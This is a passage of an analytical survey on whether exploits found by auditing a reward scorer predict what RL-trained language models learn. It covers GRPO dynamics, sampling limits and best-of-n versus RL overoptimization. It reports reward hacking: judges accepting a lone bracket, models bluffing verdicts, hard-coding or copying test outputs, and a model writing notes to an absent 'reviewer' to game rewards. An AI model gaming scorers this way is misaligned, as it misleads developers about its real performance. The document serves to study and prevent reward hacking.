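# Whether exploits found by search predict what reinforcement-learned policies will learn

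## The question and the terms it needs

To train a language model with reinforcement learning, developers have it write answers to a set of problems, score the answers automatically, and use an algorithm to adjust the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more frequent. They use this method to teach models mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. If the scoring procedure gives high marks to some kind of bad answer, the model can learn to write mostly answers of that kind, which researchers call reward hacking. Some developers therefore look for scoring errors before training, but the errors they find may not be the ones a model later learns to exploit.

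A case from mathematics shows the difficulty. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Fixed rules compared each answer with the reference answer, and a smaller language model, the judge, rechecked any answer the rules rejected and could accept it. The group had fine-tuned this judge, R1-Distill-Verifier, from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and on a test set it recognized correct answers better than the original did. After about 450 rounds of training, the reward suddenly rose. Ratings from GPT-4o, which the group used as an independent check, showed no such improvement and later fell steeply. Most of the answers the judge wrongly accepted were either a single symbol, such as "{", or a long stretch of gibberish.

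Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, later measured how bad this flaw is. They submitted a lone "{" as the answer to 471 problems, and R1-Distill-Verifier accepted it on 63% of them. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same judge as its only source of reward. Only five of the model's 76,800 answers used any of the 14 known kinds of trick the group was tracking, and it learned none of them. So the same flawed judge ruined one training run but not the other. The runs differed in the model, in their length and in the use of rules alongside the judge, so the comparison cannot isolate a cause. But the 63% acceptance rate is not enough to predict whether a model will learn to write brackets.

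### Terms

A *scorer* is whatever produces the reward in training. It can be a reward model (a neural network trained on human feedback to give answers a numerical rating), a language model acting as judge, or an ordinary program, such as one that runs tests on submitted code. Engineers usually call such programs verifiers, and some papers also use the term for language-model judges.

An *exploit* is an output, or a kind of output, that the scorer rewards even though it fails the intended task. The bracket is one. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, gives examples in which the scorer is a program. A math checker that takes the first number in a solution as the answer will reward a solution that mentions the right number early but concludes with a wrong one. A code checker that runs only the tests the model can see will reward a program that hard-codes the answers to those tests.

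The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that a scorer accepts as correct. One can calculate it over all the wrong answers in a test set or, as Lyu and colleagues do, for one particular wrong answer across many problems. The two rates can differ widely, and the second is the one that matters for exploits. On ordinary answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, half of them right and half wrong, R1-Distill-Verifier had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones) of 97.9%. Huang and colleagues made it from a model that scored 93.3%. Ordinary answers almost never consist of a lone bracket, so this kind of test misses the verifier's flaw of accepting one.

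*Search* is any procedure that looks for exploits without training the model in question. Someone can sample many answers and inspect the ones that score well, or ask a capable model to cheat. Fuzzing means feeding the scorer many deliberately malformed answers, and a gradient-based attack uses the scorer's internals to compute a text that raises the score. An *audit* is a search done before training to decide whether a scorer is safe to train against.

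In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy* because it assigns probabilities to possible next actions. The *starting policy* is the model when reinforcement learning begins, including the effects of any earlier training. *Policy-gradient* methods draw outputs from the policy, score them, and adjust its parameters so that outputs with more reward than a baseline become more probable and the others less probable. Huang and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues both used *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which calculates the baseline from a group of outputs to the same prompt. For example, a policy might write eight answers to a hard problem, of which seven are honest failures that the judge rejects and one is a bracket that it accepts. The bracket then has the highest reward in its group, so the update makes brackets more likely.

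*Best-of-n* sampling, also called rejection sampling or reranking, draws n outputs from a fixed model and keeps the one with the highest score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) names it and policy-gradient training as the two usual ways to optimize against a reward model. If one of 64 answers is a bracket and the scorer rates it highest, best-of-64 returns the bracket. Best-of-n is a form of search because it leaves the model unchanged, so the model is no more likely to write a bracket next time.

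To compare the two methods, researchers measure how far each has moved from the starting policy, and for this they use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For a starting policy π₀ and a new policy π it is the average, over outputs x drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of how much more probable each output has become:

D(π ‖ π₀) = average over x from π of log [π(x) / π₀(x)]

If the starting policy writes a lone bracket once in a thousand answers and the trained policy writes nothing else, the trained policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is log 1,000, or about 6.9. If the starting policy wrote the bracket only once in a million answers, the divergence would double to 13.8, but the policy would need a thousand times as many attempts, on average, to find it. KL divergence is therefore a poor measure of how hard an exploit was to find. It is still the standard measure of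 optimization effort, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses it as one.

### Existence, reach and learning

People who ask whether a scorer is "hackable" often combine three questions: whether an exploit exists, whether a given policy can reach it, and whether the policy will learn it in a given training run. If there are several exploits, the third question includes which one the policy will learn first.

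Existence depends only on the scorer, so anyone can check it without a policy. Other judges besides the small one have flaws similar to the bracket flaw. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o accepted answers made only of punctuation, such as a colon, at rates of up to 35%. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, accepts the lone bracket on 84.7% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B, from the same year and family, never accepted it. A judge's size and release date are poor guides to whether it has such a flaw, so each judge needs its own test.

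Reach depends on the starting policy, because a policy-gradient method can only reinforce what the policy actually writes, and few models produce the bracket spontaneously. Lyu and colleagues found that 19 of 174,760 answers from their untrained 1.5-billion-parameter policy used any of the 14 kinds of trick. A starting policy's *propensity* for an exploit is the probability that it produces that exploit when sampled normally. Here it was so low that the group had to raise it by fine-tuning the policy on examples of the tricks before any run would learn one.

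Leike, Krueger and colleagues made an early version of this point in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which proposed training agents on rewards from a model of the user's wishes. Researchers already knew that neural networks can give wrong outputs on adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to fool them. A researcher attacking a reward model can give it any input. Leike and colleagues remarked that an agent would not necessarily have that freedom, because it has to bring the input about by acting in its environment. In a video game, for example, it cannot edit the screen directly and has to find moves that lead to a screen the reward model scores wrongly. They made this remark in a single sentence and did not test it experimentally. The constraint does not make the reward model safe, since the same passage also reproduces a result from Atari games in which an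 agent trained against a frozen reward model did find such moves. The reward model's estimate of the agent's performance climbed while its real game score collapsed.

Language models face a slightly different constraint. They can in principle send the scorer almost any string, because their text goes straight to it and they give almost any string some probability, however small. But the policy has to write the string often enough during training for the rewards to reinforce it.

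Even then, the policy may not learn the exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined models that learned to program against incomplete sets of tests. In 11.9% to 13.9% of the GRPO groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was wrong, so training rewarded only wrong code in those groups. Yet the amount of rewarded wrong code stayed flat or fell as training continued. The policy already made these mistakes before training and did not learn to make more of them during those runs.

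The settings of a training run also affect how soon a policy learns an exploit. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained models on programming problems with a known loophole and recorded when at least half of the outputs exploited it. Policies that cheated more at the start sometimes took longer to reach that point. The same starting policy reached it at quite different times when the researchers changed the order of the problems, the number of outputs per problem or the learning rate. The timing also varied between repeated runs with identical settings.

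Lyu and colleagues observed that a successful exploit tends to crowd out the rest, so each of their runs produced only one or two. An audit that finds a dozen flaws is therefore a poor forecast unless it also ranks them by how likely each is to be exploited first. They propose ranking flaws by propensity multiplied by FPR, a score they call exposure.

### Four ways an audit can turn out

A search either finds an exploit or does not, and a training run either learns it or does not.

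| Search | Training | Example | For someone who relies on the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Learned | Lyu and colleagues: the judge Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepts "{" on 69% of problems, and policies fine-tuned to write it in about 2.5% of answers were exploiting it by step 40 | The warning was right, and a repair before the run would have been worth making |
| Found | Not learned | Huang and colleagues: the model behind R1-Distill-Verifier accepts symbol-only answers 23.6% of the time, and their 7-billion-parameter policy never exploited it | A false alarm for this run, though perhaps not for a stronger policy |
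| Not found | Learned | Huang and colleagues: accuracy tests favored R1-Distill-Verifier, and the policy then discovered the bracket | A miss: the audit gave false comfort |
| Not found | Not learned | Huang and colleagues: the judge xVerify-3B-Ia accepts symbol-only answers 0.2% of the time, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's | The clearance was right, for this policy and a run of this length |

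Some of these examples are better evidence about forecasting than others. Huang and colleagues built their collection of tricks after the bracket had appeared in training, so most of their cases compare search with training after the fact. The exception is xVerify, which they chose to train against because it had withstood the probes. The miss in the table is less worrying than an exploit that nobody thought to list would be, because the check before that run was an accuracy test, and a deliberate search might well have tried a lone symbol.

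A false alarm can lead a developer to reject a useful judge. The judge in the second row failed the probes badly, and a cautious developer would have discarded it and gone back to fixed rules. But Huang and colleagues found that rules reject about 14% of correct answers on average. In their main experiment, training with the flawed judge as a supplement to the rules gave the best result, an average of 57.3 on a set of mathematics benchmarks, against 55.0 for the rules alone. Discarding the judge would have given up those 2.3 points to avoid an exploit that this policy never learned. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to take advantage of the flaw, in which case a stronger one would learn the exploit.

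If search misses an exploit that the policy then learns, the developer loses at least the training run. The 325 runs that Deng and colleagues carried out, on models of no more than 4 billion parameters, took about 9,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, or roughly 28 hours each. By contrast, Lyu and colleagues audited their judges in about 12 hours on one smaller processor, and Ray's fuzzing of programs needs no graphics processor. The difference is greater for a large developer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after signs of reward hacking. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and to add many disclaimers to satisfy a reward for honesty. In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training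 environments (the tasks together with their scorers) for about a month, and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults that ranged from exploitable rewards to broken tasks.

A person had to decide what to do about every flagged environment, and problems came in faster than staff could filter or fix them. In some cases reviewers dismissed a warning as a false positive, so the flawed environment stayed in training longer than it should have. Reviewers in that position need to know which flaws the next model is likely to exploit.

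## How a policy finds an exploit and learns it

Training can teach a policy to exploit a scorer without anyone looking for the flaw. In each training step of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems. The judge accepted or rejected each of the 256 answers, GRPO made those that scored above their group's average slightly more probable, and the next step began from the altered policy. Each run had 300 steps. Ray notes that a policy needs only repeated rewards to learn an exploit this way, not access to the scorer's source code.

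### The sampling limit

Because training can directly reinforce only what the policy writes, the number of answers in a run limits which exploits the policy can find. A run of 300 steps with 256 answers each produces 76,800 answers. Suppose the starting policy has a propensity of 1 in 10,000 for some exploit, and that this stays constant. The run will then contain about eight instances, and almost certainly at least one. With a propensity of 1 in a million, the expected number is 0.077, and the chance of seeing even one is

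1 − (1 − 0.000001)^76,800 ≈ 0.07

or about 7%. If the scorer accepts the exploit only half the time, the number of rewarded instances halves as well.

In practice the propensity changes, and it may well fall. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles. In a typical puzzle a key opens a chest, but sometimes it jams, and sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer will work. After two failures with the key, switching to the hammer is usually the better choice. The rare action here is the right one rather than an exploit, but a policy-gradient method responds to both in the same way because it learns only from the reward. When the pre-training games showed the switch in at most 1 of 232 such decisions, none of 90 reinforcement-learning runs learned it. Reinforcement learning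 also cut the small probability that the models had given the hammer by between a quarter and a half. The key still won most games, so training made it more probable, which lowered the probability of the hammer.

A few successes are usually not enough either. Before each run, the researchers calculated the expected number of groups of attempts with at least one win using the rare action. If each attempt wins this way with probability w, a group of N attempts contains such a win with probability 1 − (1 − w)^N, and the expected count is the sum of these probabilities over all groups. The policy learned the action in about one run in ten when this count was 10, in half the runs when it was about 35, and in about nine in ten when it was 80. The number of attempts predicted learning less well, because a second win in the same group adds little. With 102,400 attempts per run, the policy learned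 the action in nine of ten runs with groups of 4 or 16, but in only one of ten with groups of 256.

The same calculation predicted the results of longer runs. When the group allowed four or eight times as many attempts for the switch that no run had learned, 15 of 20 runs learned it, and the calculation had predicted 15.1. These models had at most 85 million parameters, and the threshold of 35 is specific to this game and these settings. A lower learning rate, for instance, doubled or tripled it. If the threshold did apply to the math run above, eight instances of an exploit would rarely be enough to teach it.

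### Why rare exploits grow slowly

A simple model shows how the starting probability affects the time an exploit needs. Suppose the policy has two options on a prompt: the exploit, with probability p, and an honest attempt, with probability 1 − p. On average the exploit earns D more reward. The policy stores a number for each option, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each one and divides by the sum. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the exact update for such a policy. In each step a logit changes by

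learning rate × probability of the option × (reward of the option − average reward)

The exploit's reward exceeds the average by (1 − p)D, so its logit rises at a rate of p(1 − p)D. The honest attempt's logit falls at the same rate, and the gap between them widens at 2p(1 − p)D. When the gap widens by a small amount, p rises by p(1 − p) times that amount. Multiplying the two gives

dp/dt = 2D p²(1 − p)² ≈ 2D p² for small p

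where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. One factor of p is there because the policy collects the exploit's reward only as often as it writes the exploit. The other comes from the softmax, in which a given change in a logit moves a small probability by only a small amount. Integrating the approximate equation from a starting probability p₀ gives

1/p₀ − 1/p = 2D t

so the exploit takes over after a time of roughly 1/(2D p₀). An exploit that starts out ten times rarer takes ten times as long. Most of that time passes while the exploit is still rare. Starting from 1 in 10,000, it spends about nine tenths of the time just getting to 1 in 1,000. On a chart of the training run this would look like a long flat line followed by a sudden jump.

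*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) applies the same equation to a policy that mixes several whole behaviors. It proves that if two behaviors share the highest reward, the one that starts out more common pulls further ahead. For example, if two equally rewarded exploits start at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 answers, the first is initially twice as frequent as the second. By the paper's equations, it is about eleven times as frequent when it reaches 15% of answers. So a modest difference in starting frequency can decide which exploit a run learns.

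A different kind of update would make rarity matter much less. A natural-gradient method measures the size of a step by how much it changes the output probabilities, where an ordinary gradient method measures the change in the parameters. This removes one of the factors of p:

dp/dt = D p(1 − p)

This is the replicator equation from biology and game theory. The exploit now takes a time of about log(1/p₀)/D to reach one half. Lowering p₀ from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million multiplies that time by only 1.5, compared with about 100 under the ordinary update. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) proposed a one-line change to policy-gradient training that produces updates of this kind, because the ordinary ones adapted too slowly in games where the best move changes.

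These growth rates assume that training can calculate the average effect of every option, but in practice it has to estimate those effects from samples. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, show that the replicator-style update then has to correct for the probability of each sampled action, which makes it noisier than the ordinary update. Such corrections don't help with an exploit that the policy has never sampled. For GRPO, Lyu and colleagues measured onset times roughly inversely proportional to exposure, as the ordinary gradient would suggest.

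### What GRPO rewards

GRPO does not use the raw reward but an *advantage*, which depends on the other answers in the group. Take a group of eight answers in which the scorer accepts a share q, giving 1 for each accepted answer and 0 for each rejected one. The average reward is q, so an accepted answer lies 1 − q above it. Standard GRPO divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For eight answers the sample standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7), so the advantage of an accepted answer is

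(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q))

If the scorer accepts one of eight answers, that answer has an advantage of 2.47, and each of the seven others has one of −0.35. If it accepts five of the eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of 0.72, and each rejected one has −1.21. Training therefore reinforces the same exploit much more strongly on a problem where honest attempts usually fail. In the runs by Lyu and colleagues, the vulnerable judges at first accepted about a fifth of the answers on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones. A rewarded answer had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on the hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on the easy ones.

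When all eight rewards are the same, each equals the average and the policy learns nothing from the group. This can happen because every answer fails or because every answer succeeds through an exploit. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes training against a verifier that wrongly accepted answers close to the right number. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so almost every output earned the reward and training stalled.

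An exploit can also earn rewards and still become rarer during training. Suppose the scorer accepts an exploit 40% of the time, on problems where it accepts about five answers in eight. The exploit's advantage is 0.72 when accepted and −1.21 when rejected. The average is 0.4 × 0.72 − 0.6 × 1.21, or about −0.43, so training makes the exploit less common. In general, an exploit becomes more common only if its false-positive rate is higher than the share of the group's answers that the scorer accepts. Lyu and colleagues observed a borderline case with a fake system message that instructed the judge to accept. The judge accepted it on 30% of problems but also accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary output, and the exploit's frequency stayed flat.

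The average reward an exploit has to beat also changes during training. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked models whether a Python function was correct. The verdict "correct" always earned a fixed reward, because no test can prove a program right. "Buggy" earned a reward only if the model also gave an input on which the function failed. Calling a buggy program correct is therefore a bluff that always earns the fixed reward.

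For groups of n answers, they calculate the average push toward the honest verdict as

(n − 1) × h(1 − h) × (expected reward of the honest verdict − expected reward of the bluff)

where h is the probability of the honest verdict. This has the same form as p(1 − p)D in the two-option model, so the growth law carries over. Their version of GRPO subtracts the group's average but does not divide by the standard deviation. Dividing would increase the advantage of a lone success in a group of eight from 0.875 to 2.47. But the group would still have to contain the exploit, and for a rare exploit the chance of that is about 8p.

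An honest attempt may earn less than a bluff only because the model is not yet good at it. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on a logic task with the same kind of reward, setting the rewards so that an honest attempt initially earned about 5% less than a bluff. In all four runs, the model at first bluffed more, and its share of honest verdicts fell to between 6% and 48%. But its honest attempts were also becoming valid more often, and by step 160 the share had recovered to between 68% and 85%. In four control runs, honest attempts were rewarded at random, at the model's initial success rate, so improving earned nothing, and all four runs ended in bluffing. Comparing expected rewards on the starting policy would not have distinguished the two setups.

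Another high-reward option can also slow the learning of an exploit. Mei and colleagues give an example with three options whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. If their starting probabilities are 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy quickly learns the best option. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the second-best option becomes dominant first. The average reward is then close to 0.9, so the best option has an advantage of only about 0.1 and its probability grows very slowly. The same can happen between exploits. Once one exploit makes up most of each group, the average reward approaches that exploit's acceptance rate, and only an exploit that the scorer accepts more often can displace it. Lyu and colleagues observed one exploit later displacing another in six runs, and each time the new exploit had the higher false-positive rate.

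### Learning across prompts

The two-option model leaves out sampling noise, the optimizer's adjustments to each step and the many tokens that make up an answer, among other things. Its most serious simplification is treating each prompt separately. A neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so rewarding an exploit on one problem can make it more likely on others.

Bottman and Oblomkov estimate this effect by comparing gradients. A prompt's gradient is the direction in which moving the parameters makes a given verdict more probable. The more closely two prompts' gradients align, the more an update on one changes the verdict on the other. In the logic task, they compared the average alignment between problems with different right answers to the average among problems of the type where bluffing was possible. The ratio was 1.03, so at the start of training an update moved the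 verdict on both types almost equally.

In one run of the puzzle experiments, the policy never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine obstacles tested, yet its probability of switching tools there rose by 93 percentage points. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of the obstacles and 53 on all nine. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues conclude that the runs reinforced the general skill of trying the other tool after a failure, rather than the use of one tool on one chest. The sampling limit therefore applies to the behavior as a whole, so a policy can learn to use an exploit on a prompt where it has never sampled it, as long as it succeeds with something similar often enough elsewhere.

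Rewards for correct answers can spread in the same way and teach an exploit. In the Python task, answering "correct" is right for a correct program and a bluff for a buggy one, so reinforcing that answer on correct programs also makes bluffing more likely. With rewards that made honest attempts worth 25% more than bluffs, a model trained on both kinds of program identified only 26% of the buggy ones at step 10. When Bottman and Oblomkov left out the correct programs, the model identified 92% of the buggy ones. This was a single run, and by step 30 that model called every correct program buggy.

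Reinforcement can also select a whole set of behaviors because one of them is useful. Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model to answer questions as either "Alice" or "Bob", each about half the time. Alice answered correctly when a question was labeled A and refused when it was labeled B, and Bob did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labeled A. The model became Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on questions labeled B, which were otherwise identical, fell from 40% to zero. They had built the two characters for this test, so the experiment shows that such selection can happen, but not how often it does. If exploits work the same way, a policy may pick up a bad habit because it came with something useful.

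### Stepping stones

Some exploits take more than one step. In a programming task, for example, the policy might open the file of tests and then copy the expected outputs into its program. Suppose the starting policy opens the file in 1 of 1,000 attempts, and copies the outputs in 1 of every 1,000 attempts in which it opens the file. It would then complete the exploit in 1 of a million attempts, so a run of 76,800 attempts would have a 7% chance of including it at least once.

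Now suppose that reading the tests also helps the policy write honest programs. If its behavior stays the same, it will open the file about 77 times, and each time it may earn a reward without cheating. If training raises the probability of opening the file to one half, the whole exploit has a probability of 1 in 2,000, even though the policy is no more likely than before to copy what it finds. Another 76,800 attempts would contain about 38 instances of the exploit. Researchers disagree about how far training extends what models can do, but in this example it only changes how often the policy does something it could already do.

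Sampling from the starting policy cannot show this. An audit of 76,800 samples would most likely miss the complete exploit. It would probably include dozens of cases where the policy opened the tests, but those would look harmless and give no sign that the behavior would soon become 500 times as common. To anticipate that increase, an auditor would have to identify which intermediate steps the scorer rewards, then sample again as if the policy had already learned them.

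Intermediate rewards can also make an exploit harder to learn. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a chain of decisions in which the best action at each point becomes less likely until the policy has learned the right action two places earlier. By the time the action would be advantageous, it may be too rare for the policy to sample. In such a case, the starting policy's propensity is too high an estimate of the chance that the policy will learn the exploit.

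### What reachability depends on

An exploit's *reachability* is how likely a given training run is to sample it often enough, and with enough reward, to learn it. Besides the factors above, it depends on terms that many developers add to the reward to limit how the policy changes. A KL penalty charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the starting policy. In the two-option model, if the penalty has weight β, the best the policy can do is to reach

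odds of the exploit = starting odds × e^(D/β)

With D = 1 and β = 0.1, an exploit that starts at 1 in a million can never exceed about 2% of answers, while one that starts at 1 in 100 can still grow to more than 99%. The penalty therefore protects mainly against exploits that were initially rare. In the puzzle runs, the policy needed about one and a half times as many successful groups under a strong KL penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, GRPO still raises the probability of an accepted answer above the reference model's. The proof covers all accepted answers, so the increase could come from correct answers or from exploits.

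An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many outputs. Mei and colleagues prove that the bonus can speed up learning considerably when training uses exact gradients. The bonus also keeps rare outputs from disappearing, some of which may be exploits.

These factors differ in how much a developer can find out about them before training:

| Factor | Effect on the exploit | What one can know before training |
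|---|---|---|
| Propensity | Sets how often the policy first samples it | Measurable by sampling, unless the exploit is too rare to show up |
| Acceptance | Sets how often a sampled instance earns a reward | Measurable by submitting the exploit to the scorer on many prompts |
| Competing rewards | Set the average that the exploit has to beat | The initial average, but not how much honest answers will improve |
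| Run length | Gives the policy more chances to sample it | Known, if the developer fixes the number of steps |
| Intermediate rewards | Make the steps toward it more common or rarer | Partly, by scoring the steps separately |
| Generalization between prompts | Spreads it to prompts where the policy never sampled it | An early estimate from comparing gradients, which may change during training |
| Entropy and KL terms | Keep rare outputs alive, or hold the policy near its starting point | The settings, though their effect on a large network is hard to calculate |

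## Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning against the same reward model

Best-of-n sampling is an easy way to test how a scorer holds up under optimization before training, since it needs only a pool of outputs and their scores. Researchers have compared it with reinforcement learning against the same reward models. Their experiments suggest that best-of-n can tell a developer a good deal about how much training will *over-optimize* a scorer, which means raising its score past the point where real quality starts to fall. Best-of-n is weaker evidence about which exploit the policy will learn.

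### A large reward model in place of people

Observing over-optimization requires knowing the real quality of many outputs, and human ratings on that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this cost by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labeled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They used 90% of these labels to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The optimization method was either best-of-n or *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update changes the policy.

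Under both methods the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted one formula to each method:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d)

A score of zero is the starting policy's average. The coefficient a describes the early gain and b the loss from over-optimization, and each method has its own values of both. For best-of-n, setting the derivative to zero gives a − 2bd = 0, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) with a value of a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the peak score, but that is the distance at which the peak occurs.) For reinforcement learning, it gives a − b log d − b = 0, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), with a score of b exp(a/b − 1). The best-of-n score returns to zero at twice its peak distance,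 and the reinforcement-learning score at about 2.7 times its own peak distance.

The group tested the best-of-n formula more rigorously than the one for reinforcement learning. They chose the best-of-n formula when they had seen results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the formula's coefficients to the early part of each run and compared the resulting curve with the rest.

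Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimization. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller policy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. This is some evidence that a stronger policy doesn't always exploit a scorer more, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the formulas might fail for models that can.

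Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise the gold score, and also to lower it again. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, whereas each reinforcement learning step starts from the policy the previous step produced. But the two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the two scores at first and later reached a somewhat higher peak gold score. A developer who has used best-of-n to measure how real quality changes as the proxy score rises therefore has a rough forecast for reinforcement learning against the same reward model.

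Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that the expected true quality of the output chosen by best-of-n sampling can change direction at most once as n grows. If it rises and then falls, the cause is the winner's curse. The highest-scoring of many outputs is often one that the scorer overrates, just as the highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth.

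### How far best-of-n reaches

The KL divergence of best-of-n follows from n alone, provided that no two outputs have the same score. For any output, let u be the share of the starting policy's outputs that score lower. For a single sample, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples it has density n u^(n−1), so best-of-n makes an output n u^(n−1) times as probable as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor. Since log u averages −1/n for the best of n samples,

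KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence between best-of-64 sampling and the starting policy is about 3.2 nats. An exploit that makes up 1% of the starting policy's outputs appears at least once among 64 samples with probability 1 − 0.99^64, or 47%. If the reward model scores it above everything else the policy writes, best-of-64 will return it on almost half of all prompts. An exploit that makes up 1 in 100,000 outputs needs about 69,000 samples per prompt, or about 10 nats, to have a 50% chance of appearing.

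Drawing that many samples takes a lot of compute. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, needed about 700 hours on A100 processors to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. At the same rate, 69,000 answers per prompt would take nearly 3,900 hours. An auditor who pools answers across prompts needs fewer per prompt. If the rare exploit is equally likely on every prompt, the group's 12.5 million answers would contain it about 125 times, even though best-of-12,500 would return it on at most 12% of prompts.

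Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n sampling does. Most of the PPO runs by Coste and colleagues stayed below a KL divergence of 150, but by the formula for best-of-n's divergence, best-of-n would need more than 10^65 samples per prompt to reach 150. The comparison is rough because they had to estimate PPO's KL divergence differently. A larger divergence also doesn't necessarily mean more exploitation, since a policy can change in ways that don't affect the reward.

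When outputs can tie, as they do under a verifier that just accepts or rejects, the formula gives only an upper bound. Suppose the verifier accepts half of all outputs and best-of-n breaks ties at random. As n grows, the result approaches a random accepted output, which has a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.7 nats. The divergence can't exceed that limit and is already very close to it at 64 samples, so going to 64,000 adds practically nothing.

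### Why similar averages can hide different exploits

A policy produces its answer before that answer is scored, but best-of-n sampling chooses among answers that have already been scored. Suppose that on a hard problem, a verifier accepts 20% of honest attempts and 60% of attempts at an exploit, and that the exploit makes up 1% of the starting policy's outputs. Accepted honest attempts are then 19.8% of all outputs and accepted exploits are 0.6%, so best-of-64 returns the exploit only about 3% of the time. In training, however, an attempt at the exploit earns three times as much reward on average as an honest attempt. The exploit grows slowly while it is rare, as the growth law predicts, but it can eventually take over unless honest attempts improve or something else in the training holds it back. An auditor who looked only at the best-of-n outputs would probably dismiss it as a minor flaw.

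Best-of-n also chooses separately for every prompt. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy's top-scoring answer was "A sponge", the traditional answer. With n between 100 and 1,000 it was a sentence about a tornado, at 3,000 one about a bore hole, and at 30,000 one about a pothole. These answers share no trick that a policy could reuse on other prompts. The gold score fell from 0.48 for the sponge to −0.34 for the tornado, then rose to 0.55 for the pothole, so even the gold model scored a wrong answer above the right one. The curves are smooth only after averaging over many prompts.

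Unlike best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning carries what it learns from one prompt to others, which favors behavior that earns rewards on many of them. For example, best-of-n might return answers to 1,000 prompts, each overrated by half a point for a different reason. A policy trained with reinforcement learning might instead learn to open every answer with the same flattering phrase, which the reward model also overrates by half a point. The average gap between proxy and gold scores is the same in both cases, so the score curves can't distinguish them, even though only the trained policy has learned an exploit that someone could name and repair.

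There is, however, a theoretical argument that the two methods should find the same exploits. With a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal policy for any number of possible outputs follows the same rule as in the two-option model:

π(x) proportional to π₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β)

where r(x) is the score of output x. Khalaf and colleagues studied a variant of best-of-n that draws the number of samples at random from a Poisson distribution. Assuming uniformly distributed scores, they found that at the same average score its KL divergence is within 0.01 nats of the ideal policy's. If training reached this ideal, a best-of-n audit would show almost the same exploits in almost the same proportions.

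In practice, a policy trained with reinforcement learning may not reach the ideal policy, which has the smallest KL divergence from the initial policy of any policy with the same average score. The policies that Gao and colleagues trained had moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-n did for a similar amount of optimization, so they cannot have been close to the ideal. Some of the extra distance may come from harmless changes in wording, so this does not prove that their exploits differed from those of best-of-n, but it undermines the theoretical case for expecting the same exploits.

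Training also changes which outputs search is likely to find. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) reports that best-of-n sampling gives worse results for large n after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The likely reason is that training concentrates probability on fewer kinds of answer and makes some rare outputs that used to be selected even rarer.

### A defense that worked better under best-of-n

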